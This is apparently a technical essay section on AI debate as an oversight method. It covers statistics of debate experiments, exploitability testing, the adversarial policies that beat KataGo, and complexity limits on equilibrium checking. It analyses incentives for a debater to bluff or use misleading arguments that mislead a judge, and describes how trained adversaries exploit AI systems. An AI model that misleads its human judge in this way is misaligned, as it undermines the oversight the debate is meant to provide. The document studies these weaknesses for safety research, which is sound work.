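The one-tailed p-value of 0.045 is weak evidence. A one-tailed test counts only improvements as surprising, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Making three comparisons with the control also raised the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. Multiplying the p-value by three, a common correction, gives 0.135. The debates also appear to have used the same 100 questions in every setting. If so, a test that compared the results question by question would have been more suitable.

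Even a much smaller p-value would not show that the honest debater needed a mixed strategy. The debaters took turns, so the theory gives no reason to expect mixing to help. The debater arguing for the wrong answer also received the noise. Much of the gain may have come from the judge being more willing to decide, since the share of debates without a verdict also fell (p = 0.035). The experiment supports only the conclusion that adding noise and sampling may have helped this judge with these debaters.

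Judge accuracy is also a common measure in other debate experiments. In the literature that Buhl and colleagues review, debate improved accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not when they had little or no such advantage. Accuracy reflects only the opponents the debaters faced, so it doesn't measure exploitability, which depends on the worst-case opponent. Buhl and colleagues propose holding one debater fixed and training the other further against it, which comes closer to measuring exploitability. The fixed debater's temperature would also have to stay the same, because lowering it can make an unexploitable policy exploitable.

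### Varied wording and varied strategy

A model that never repeats a sentence may still be easy to predict. Suppose a debater has two arguments, each with its own rebuttal, and uses the first 90% of the time. If it can phrase each argument in 500 equally likely ways, the likeliest single text has probability 0.0018, so the min-entropy of the text is about 9 bits. An opponent who prepares the first rebuttal still wins 90% of the time, so the debater's guaranteed win probability is only 0.1. The relevant min-entropy is that of the choice between arguments, which is about 0.15 bits.

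Two messages are strategically equivalent if they do equally well against everything the opponent might do. Measures of diversity don't usually group messages this way. On NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers to open-ended questions, Misaki and Akiba raised DeepSeek-R1's score for distinct answers from 4.70 to 6.19 with eight answers per question. For most questions, the model used its random string to choose from a list of answers, which could amount to a change of strategy. For creative tasks, it more often filled in the details of a template, which might leave the main argument unchanged.

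The objection doesn't apply to every game, because whether wording matters depends on how the opponent can attack. In the tagged version of the certificate game, randomizing only the tag is enough. In the joint drawing of random numbers, a single digit can decide the outcome.

### Could the honest side have to bluff?

The rules of a refereed game let the honest prover make false statements, so it could have the same reason to bluff as a poker player.

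In the games described so far, mixing doesn't require lying. The yes-prover in the certificate game chooses among valid certificates, and a random number sent to help draw an outcome isn't a claim. Kovařík and Carey leave false statements out of their main model because lying is unprofitable when the other debater can expose a lie and the judge can check and punish it.

A small invented game shows how bluffing can become necessary. The true answer is yes. The referee privately gives the yes-prover a supporting document half the time and nothing otherwise. The yes-prover says whether it has a document, and if it claims to have one, the no-prover may challenge it. The outcomes are:

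| What happens | Yes-prover's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| it says it has no document | 1/2 |
| it claims a document and meets no challenge | 3/4 |
| it meets a challenge and has the document | 1 |
| it meets a challenge and has no document | 0 |

If the yes-prover always tells the truth, the no-prover never challenges, and the yes-prover wins with probability (3/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.625. That is below the threshold of 2/3. Now suppose that it falsely claims a document one third of the time when it has none. Without a challenge, it wins with probability

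1/2 · 3/4 + 1/2 · (1/3 · 3/4 + 2/3 · 1/2) = 2/3.

If the no-prover challenges every claim, the probability is

1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · (1/3 · 0 + 2/3 · 1/2) = 2/3.

No other strategy guarantees more, so the prover with the true answer has to lie occasionally to meet the threshold. These bluffs give the no-prover a reason to challenge, and the yes-prover gains from a challenge when it really has the document.

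A designer can remove this incentive by letting an unchallenged claim win with probability 1 instead of 3/4. The yes-prover then gains nothing from challenges, and telling the truth guarantees it 3/4, which is the best it can do.

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues defines honesty as giving correct answers, so the bluffing prover might count as honest by that standard. A judge who relied on the prover's supporting statements as well as its final answer would still be misled.

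Irving and colleagues describe another incentive to mislead, which doesn't depend on hidden information. If only winning counts, a debater that is behind benefits from taking risks. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1 and a positive score wins. A sound argument would score −0.1, while a misleading one would score 0.2 with probability 0.3 and −0.8 otherwise. Only the misleading argument can win, so the debater does better by using it. If the debater's reward is the score itself, the sound argument is better, because the misleading one averages −0.5.

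## Checking whether observed play is equilibrium play

A prover's win rate against one opponent can't show whether it plays an equilibrium strategy. Suppose the no-prover in the certificate game blocks each of the 8 certificates equally often. A yes-prover that always sends the third certificate then wins 7/8 of its games, and so does one that picks uniformly at random. The fixed choice has a guarantee of 0 and the uniform mixture a guarantee of 7/8, but their win rates against this opponent would not distinguish them, however many games they played.

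A single transcript contains even less information. If the yes-prover sent the fifth certificate, it may have chosen it at random from all eight, or it may send the fifth every time. A second transcript with a different certificate would rule out a fixed choice, but not a prover that sends one certificate 90% of the time.

The direct test is to hold the strategy fixed, find a best response to it, and measure how often the strategy still wins. This win rate is the strategy's guarantee, which the referee can compare with its threshold of 2/3.

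Exploitability also depends on the value of the game, v, which is usually unknown in a large game. Researchers get around this by testing both players. If the two strategies guarantee winning probabilities of g₁ and g₂, their exploitabilities add up to

(v − g₁) + ((1 − v) − g₂) = 1 − g₁ − g₂,

and v cancels. If the yes-prover always sends the third certificate and the no-prover blocks uniformly, the sum is 1 − 0 − 1/8 = 7/8. This shows that the pair is far from equilibrium, but not which of the two provers is at fault.

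### Exact best responses

Once one player's strategy is fixed, only the other player has decisions to make. For each situation this player can distinguish, the tester lists the positions the game might be in and weights each by the probability that chance and the fixed strategy lead there. The tester then works backwards from the end of the game, picking the move with the highest weighted total payoff in each situation.

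For example, suppose the yes-prover sends the first certificate with probability 0.3 and each of the other seven with probability 0.1, and the referee tells the no-prover whether the certificate is among the first four or the last four. After "first four", the no-prover should block the first certificate, which wins 0.3 of all games. After "last four", blocking any one of the last four wins 0.1 of all games. The best response therefore wins with probability 0.4, so the yes-prover's guarantee is 0.6, compared with 0.7 without the hint.

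To test a neural network in this way, *NashDreamer* queries it in every situation of the real game, records the probabilities, and computes an exact best response to them. The calculation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware for the five games that Rudolph and colleagues studied.

Larger games need more efficient methods. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, and a computer that examined three billion of them per second would need ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) reduced the work to 76 processor-days in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. Their program walks through the game as a spectator would see it, with the bets and shared cards but not the private hands. At each point it handles all of a player's possible private hands together, up to 1,326 of them, so it can look up the fixed strategy's probabilities once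 instead of once per hand. It also treats hands that differ only in interchangeable suits as the same and splits the rest of the calculation into 24,570 independent parts.

Johanson and colleagues applied this method to programs from a 2010 poker competition. The table shows each program's average result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, and its exploitability, both in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game.

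| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (runoff version) | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Hyperborean and PULPO did almost equally well against Rockhopper, yet PULPO was about three times as exploitable. PULPO played a pure strategy, which was more exploitable but did better against weak opponents. It won the competition's other event, which rewarded total winnings against all the entrants. Johanson and colleagues doubt that an opponent could win the full exploitable amount without knowing the whole strategy in advance. Their doubt matters little for a refereed game, because the definition covers every possible opponent.

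They also found that measuring exploitability in a simplified game can be misleading. Poker programs of the time solved a smaller version of hold'em and then played the real one. As the solver ran longer, exploitability kept falling in the small game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. The same could happen to a developer who measures debaters only in shortened debates.

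Researchers still often compute exploitability only in very small games. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games for training, reports it for two small poker games and scores methods in the other six against a pre-trained opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that scores against fixed opponents can favor brittle agents that exploit one opponent's quirks. Rudolph and colleagues see a different weakness in results from very small games, where a learner visits the same few situations repeatedly and has to get the probabilities exactly right. In a large game, it must play reasonably well in situations it has never seen.

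### Opponents that give a lower bound

When an exact best response is too hard to compute, a tester can use any strong opponent instead. No opponent wins more on average than the best response, so the opponent's success gives a lower bound on exploitability. If a trained opponent beats the honest debater 60% of the time, the debater's guarantee is at most 0.4. But if it wins only 10% of the time, the guarantee could still be 0, because a better opponent may exist.

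In poker, researchers have used a method called local best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, applied it to two-player no-limit hold'em, which has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The method works as follows:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all the private hands the opponent might hold.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, multiply the probability of each hand by the chance that the opponent's strategy would take that action with it, and rescale.
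3. For each possible bet, calculate the expected winnings on the assumption that nobody bets again after the opponent's reply.
4. Make the most profitable bet, or fold if nothing is profitable.

The method needs access to the opponent's strategy, because step 2 depends on what the opponent would have done with other hands. The method searches only one action ahead, so it takes much less computation than finding a full best response.

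The top three programs in the 2016 competition finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of each other. But local best response beat every competition program that Lisý and Bowling tested by more than 3,180 thousandths per hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 750.

The size of the bound depended heavily on the method's setup. The table shows the method's winnings, in the same unit, when it had 56 bet sizes to choose from. One version could bet from the start, and the other only in the last two of the four rounds.

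| Program | Betting in all rounds | Betting in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Waiting helps because the method is greedy. When allowed to bet early, it bets before the opponent's play has revealed much about their hand, or makes the opponent fold before the pot has grown. Testing only the first version would have revealed less than an eighth of Hyperborean 2013's weakness.

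Lisý and Bowling also give a case in which local best response fails to detect that a program can be exploited. The program distinguished every possible hand but used only a few bet sizes. Restricted to those same sizes, local best response lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a true best response with those sizes wins 90. When allowed more bet sizes, local best response won 2,403.

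*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaced the poker-specific rules with reinforcement learning. With one player's policy fixed, the game becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem, and the learner's final score gives the lower bound. The learner combines a neural network with a search that can consult the fixed policy but must still respect the rules about hidden information. In Liar's Dice and Leduc hold'em, it won between 86% and 97% of what an exact best response would win.

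Neither method is always better. In a simplified form of hold'em, Timbers and colleagues' learner found 99% of the possible winnings against a player who acts at random, while local best response found 65%. Against a player who always calls, the learner found only 69%, while local best response found 99% because it assumes exactly the future betting that occurs against that player. Learning is also slow. For one Leduc strategy it took 150 seconds, while the exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second, so learning makes sense only where the exact calculation is impossible.

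Timbers and colleagues also give an example in which an almost perfect player's winnings understate its opponent's weakness. In Leduc hold'em, a nearly unexploitable program beat a badly trained one but won only about 30% of what a best response would have won. An equilibrium player guards against being exploited but doesn't look for its opponent's mistakes. A developer therefore can't measure a debater's exploitability by having it debate an equilibrium opponent, even if one is available.

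A learner can also fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of its target's strategy. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' learner beat an early version of a program but never learned to beat later ones. They suspect that the learner lost every game at the start, so it got no reward that could guide it to a weakness. The same could happen to an opponent training against a skilled debater. Testers therefore often start with a weakened target and strengthen it step by step.

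### Go programs that lost to trained adversaries

The best-known warning about measuring strength in self-play comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights.

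The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. When KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, the adversary still won 72%. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Amateurs who have never seen this strategy can easily beat the adversary, so it isn't a strong Go player in general. Human experts have learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

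Go is a game of perfect information, so an optimal fixed strategy exists and the programs did not lose for lack of randomness. Self-play had not found that strategy. KataGo mostly played against versions of itself, which had no reason to build such rings, so years of improving results didn't expose the weakness. In a game with hidden moves, a program can have this kind of weakness and also be predictable.

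Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each defended program. In the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the ring attack to its training. In the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, in case the usual type of network was responsible for the weakness.

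| Defense | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| hand-made examples, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| hand-made examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| nine rounds of attack and defense, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had already faced. The adversary that won 81% of games in the third row won just 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions. Training against the attacks also took only one-eighteenth as much computation as finding them. But a developer who had tested only the old attacks would have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

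Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much computation a successful attack takes. This measure is useful for debaters too. A debater that an adversary can beat after an hour of training is worse than one that takes a month to beat, even if both have a guarantee of 0. The referee's threshold doesn't reflect this difference, because it is set for an opponent with unlimited computing power.

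### Testing recorded play

A tester who has only a record of past games and can't run the player again can still check two predictions of equilibrium theory.

In equilibrium, a player should do equally well with every move it uses. If Even wins 60% of the time with heads and 40% with tails, Even would win more by showing heads more often, so its strategy isn't a best response. A tester can compare the moves' success rates with a chi-squared test.

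In a repeated game, each choice should also be independent of the player's earlier ones. A simple way to check this is to count runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same choice. A random order of five heads and five tails has 6 runs on average, while strict alternation has 10. If Even switches sides 60% of the time, an opponent who always expects a switch guesses right 60% of the time, and Even's guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

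People usually fail these tests in the laboratory. In Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment, pairs of players chose among four cards 105 times. In equilibrium, each player chooses the joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20% of the time. The frequencies across all players came close to this, but James Brown and Robert Rosenthal showed in 1990 that individual players' choices depended on earlier rounds. Summarizing later experiments, Gauriot, Page and Wooders report that student subjects neither mix in the right proportions nor choose independently over time.

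Professional athletes have more practice and more at stake. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders published a study of serves in ten Grand Slam tennis matches. A server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver has to guess which. They divided the serves by server and by side of the court, which gave 40 data sets. The server's win rates on left and right serves differed significantly, at the 5% level, in only one of the 40, when chance alone would produce about two. But the players switched direction too often for their serves to be independent.

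In 2003, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found stronger support for the theory in 1,417 penalty kicks from professional soccer. Kickers and goalkeepers were about equally successful whichever direction they chose, and their choices were independent over time. Penalties are usually days or weeks apart, which may make it easier not to react to the last one.

Later tennis studies used far more data. *Nash at Wimbledon*, a working paper by Gauriot and colleagues, covers nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Win rates were very close to the theory for men and somewhat less so for women, and closer for higher-ranked players than for lower-ranked ones. An earlier study by Shih-Hsun Hsu, Chen-Ying Huang and Cheng-Tao Tang had disagreed with Walker and Wooders about whether serves are independent of earlier serves. *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches* (Spiliopoulos,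 2018) used about a hundred times as much data and found that they are not, even among players ranked first in the world. Lower-ranked players tended to switch too often, while the very best switched too rarely.

The win-rate result may also depend on treating each point as a separate game with two possible serves. Economists who added serves aimed at the receiver's body to the model and calculated the best strategy for a whole service game found that most elite servers could win more games than they do.

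### What these tests miss

A player can pass both tests and still be highly exploitable. Suppose the no-prover blocks uniformly, and the yes-prover draws independently in each game but sends the third certificate 90% of the time. Every certificate succeeds 7/8 of the time and the draws are independent, so the yes-prover passes both tests. But its guarantee is only 0.1, because the no-prover could switch to always blocking the third certificate.

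If the yes-prover's moves all succeed equally often, that is evidence about the no-prover's mixture, because the no-prover's blocks determine how often each certificate succeeds. To check the yes-prover's mixture, the tester has to compare the success rates of the no-prover's blocks. Blocking the third certificate wins 90% of the time, while blocking any other wins about 1.4% of the time. The tester can therefore detect the yes-prover's bias from a record of play, but only by examining both players, and only if the no-prover has tried enough different blocks.

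This also limits what we can learn from the tests about moves that nobody made. A debater may have an argument that would beat its opponent every time, but if it has never used that argument, the record contains no success rate for it. Similarly, the trick that beat KataGo was missing from ordinary games.

A language model that starts each debate without any memory of earlier ones will easily pass a test of independence over time. With ordinary random sampling and the same prompt, its choices are independent even if it strongly favors one option. The test is useful if the model sees its own earlier choices, as in some of the letter-choice experiments described in the previous section. Even then, a player that takes its choices from the digits of π would pass, although an opponent who knew this could predict every move.

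Small samples are a further problem, because a test can fail to find a difference that exists. Suppose a server wins 70% of points when serving left and 60% when serving right. With 40 serves in each direction, a test at the 5% level would miss this difference about five times in six.

### How many debates a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to compare two versions of a debater against the same opponent, and both win about half the time. Let d be the true difference in win rate. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of debates for each version is about

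n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · ½ · ½ / d².

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The factor ½ · ½ is the variance of a single result when the win rate is one half, and the factor 2 is there because both win rates are uncertain.

| Difference in win rate | Debates per version |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 99 |
| 10 points | 393 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,812 |
| 1 point | 39,245 |

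Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many debates. With 100 debates in each setting, the experiment by Chen and colleagues on noisy debaters could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, assuming the debates were independent. Running both versions on the same questions and comparing the results question by question can reduce the number of debates needed. Debating one question many times doesn't replace a varied set of questions, because the results may be peculiar to that question.

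These numbers apply to a fixed opponent. To estimate a guarantee, a developer also has to search for the strongest opponent, which takes far more work than the final comparison. If the developer trains 20 adversaries and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck. The chosen adversary should therefore play a fresh set of debates before anyone reports its win rate.

### Best responses to a small strategy

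With unlimited time, a computer could find the exact best response to any fixed strategy. The memory this takes implies a limit on how well small strategies can play.

Suppose a polynomial-size circuit computes one prover's strategy. The circuit takes the input, the messages the prover has seen so far, and a secret seed, and outputs the next message. The referee and this circuit together form a single randomized program that exchanges messages with the other prover. That prover tries to get its preferred result from the program, as in a single-prover interactive proof.

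Feige and colleagues' calculation for public messages now works even though the original game had private ones. A path in the tree is a possible record of what the remaining prover sees and sends. Let m be the number of the referee's coin tosses plus the number of bits in the seed, so there are 2ᵐ equally likely hidden strings. At the end of each path, the computer counts the hidden strings that agree with the path and make the remaining prover win. It then works back to the root as before, taking the largest count among the branches where the remaining prover sends a message and adding the counts where the program sends one.

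Dividing the number at the root by 2ᵐ gives the best response's winning probability. The method works because only one prover still has choices to make. What that prover can infer from a message depends on the fixed circuit, not on a strategy that has yet to be chosen. As before, the computer needs to store only the current path, so the problem is in PSPACE.

Finding a best response to a fixed prover is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time referee of the answer to any question in that class. If the fixed prover in a refereed game sends only blank messages, the other prover is in the same position as Shamir's single prover, and finding its best response includes working out what it can achieve alone. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case, so computing best responses is not a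 practical way to test whether debaters are playing an equilibrium.

### Why some games need large strategies

Refereed games with private messages and many rounds decide exactly the questions in EXP. Suppose that in every such game, the honest yes-prover had a small strategy within 0.1 of the best possible guarantee. "Small" means that a circuit of some fixed polynomial size computes it, and the circuit may be different for every input. A computer with polynomial memory could then answer any question in EXP:

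1. List all the circuits of the allowed size, one at a time, erasing each before going on to the next.
2. For each circuit, compute the no-prover's best response and the guarantee it leaves the yes-prover.
3. Answer yes if some circuit guarantees more than 1/2, and no otherwise.

On a yes-instance, the value is at least 2/3, so the small strategy guarantees at least 2/3 − 0.1, or about 0.57, and the computer finds it. On a no-instance, no strategy guarantees the yes-prover more than 1/3, so no circuit passes. Every problem in EXP would therefore be in PSPACE, and since PSPACE is contained in EXP, the two classes would be equal.

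Most complexity theorists believe that they are different, although nobody has proved it. If so, some refereed games have no small near-optimal strategy for the honest prover. A polynomial number of random bits is always enough to choose from a short list of strategies, so the difficulty is in computing the moves of the strategies on that list.

A neural network of polynomial size is a small circuit, so no training method could produce one that plays these games well. Its exploitability would stay high even with perfect self-play and unlimited training time. A particular game may still have small strategies. In the certificate game, the circuit can contain the eight certificates and use three bits of the seed to choose among them. A designer can also choose a protocol in which the honest prover's work is feasible, as in the debates about long computations in the previous section.

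### Recognizing an equilibrium

Checking whether play is an equilibrium can be hard even when each player moves only once. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, study games in which a circuit computes the payoffs, so a short description can cover exponentially many possible moves. They ask how hard it is to tell whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each strategy explicitly lists the moves it uses and their probabilities.

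With two players, checking whether strategies form an equilibrium is complete for coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. To prove that the strategies are not an equilibrium, it is enough to give one player's better move, since anyone can then calculate and compare the two payoffs. No comparably short proof that strategies are an equilibrium is known in general, because it would have to rule out exponentially many other moves.

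Schoenebeck and Vadhan show that the problem is as hard as anything in coNP by using a game with a single decision. A player can take a payoff of 0, or choose an input to a circuit and receive the circuit's output, which is 0 or 1. Taking 0 is an equilibrium exactly when no input makes the circuit output 1. The same problem arises in the certificate protocol without a block, where a yes-prover that sends a blank message is playing a best response exactly when no valid certificate exists, so checking its play means answering the original question.

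Allowing for small errors doesn't make the problem easier, even if the tester accepts any gain below 1. In the example, the player gains either nothing or the maximum possible payoff by switching.

Adding players makes the problem harder in a different way. When many players each mix between two moves, calculating one player's expected payoff may require adding up exponentially many outcomes. Schoenebeck and Vadhan show that an exact or nearly exact check is as hard as counting the inputs that a circuit accepts, which theorists think is much harder than finding one such input. If a fixed error such as 0.1 is acceptable, random sampling solves this version in polynomial time, because each player has only one other move to test.

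Every text a debater could write is a possible move, so sampling can estimate how well a given reply does but can't test every reply. Finding an adversary that beats the debater proves that the debater is exploitable, and anyone can confirm this by rerunning the debates. Failing to find one doesn't settle whether the debater is exploitable.
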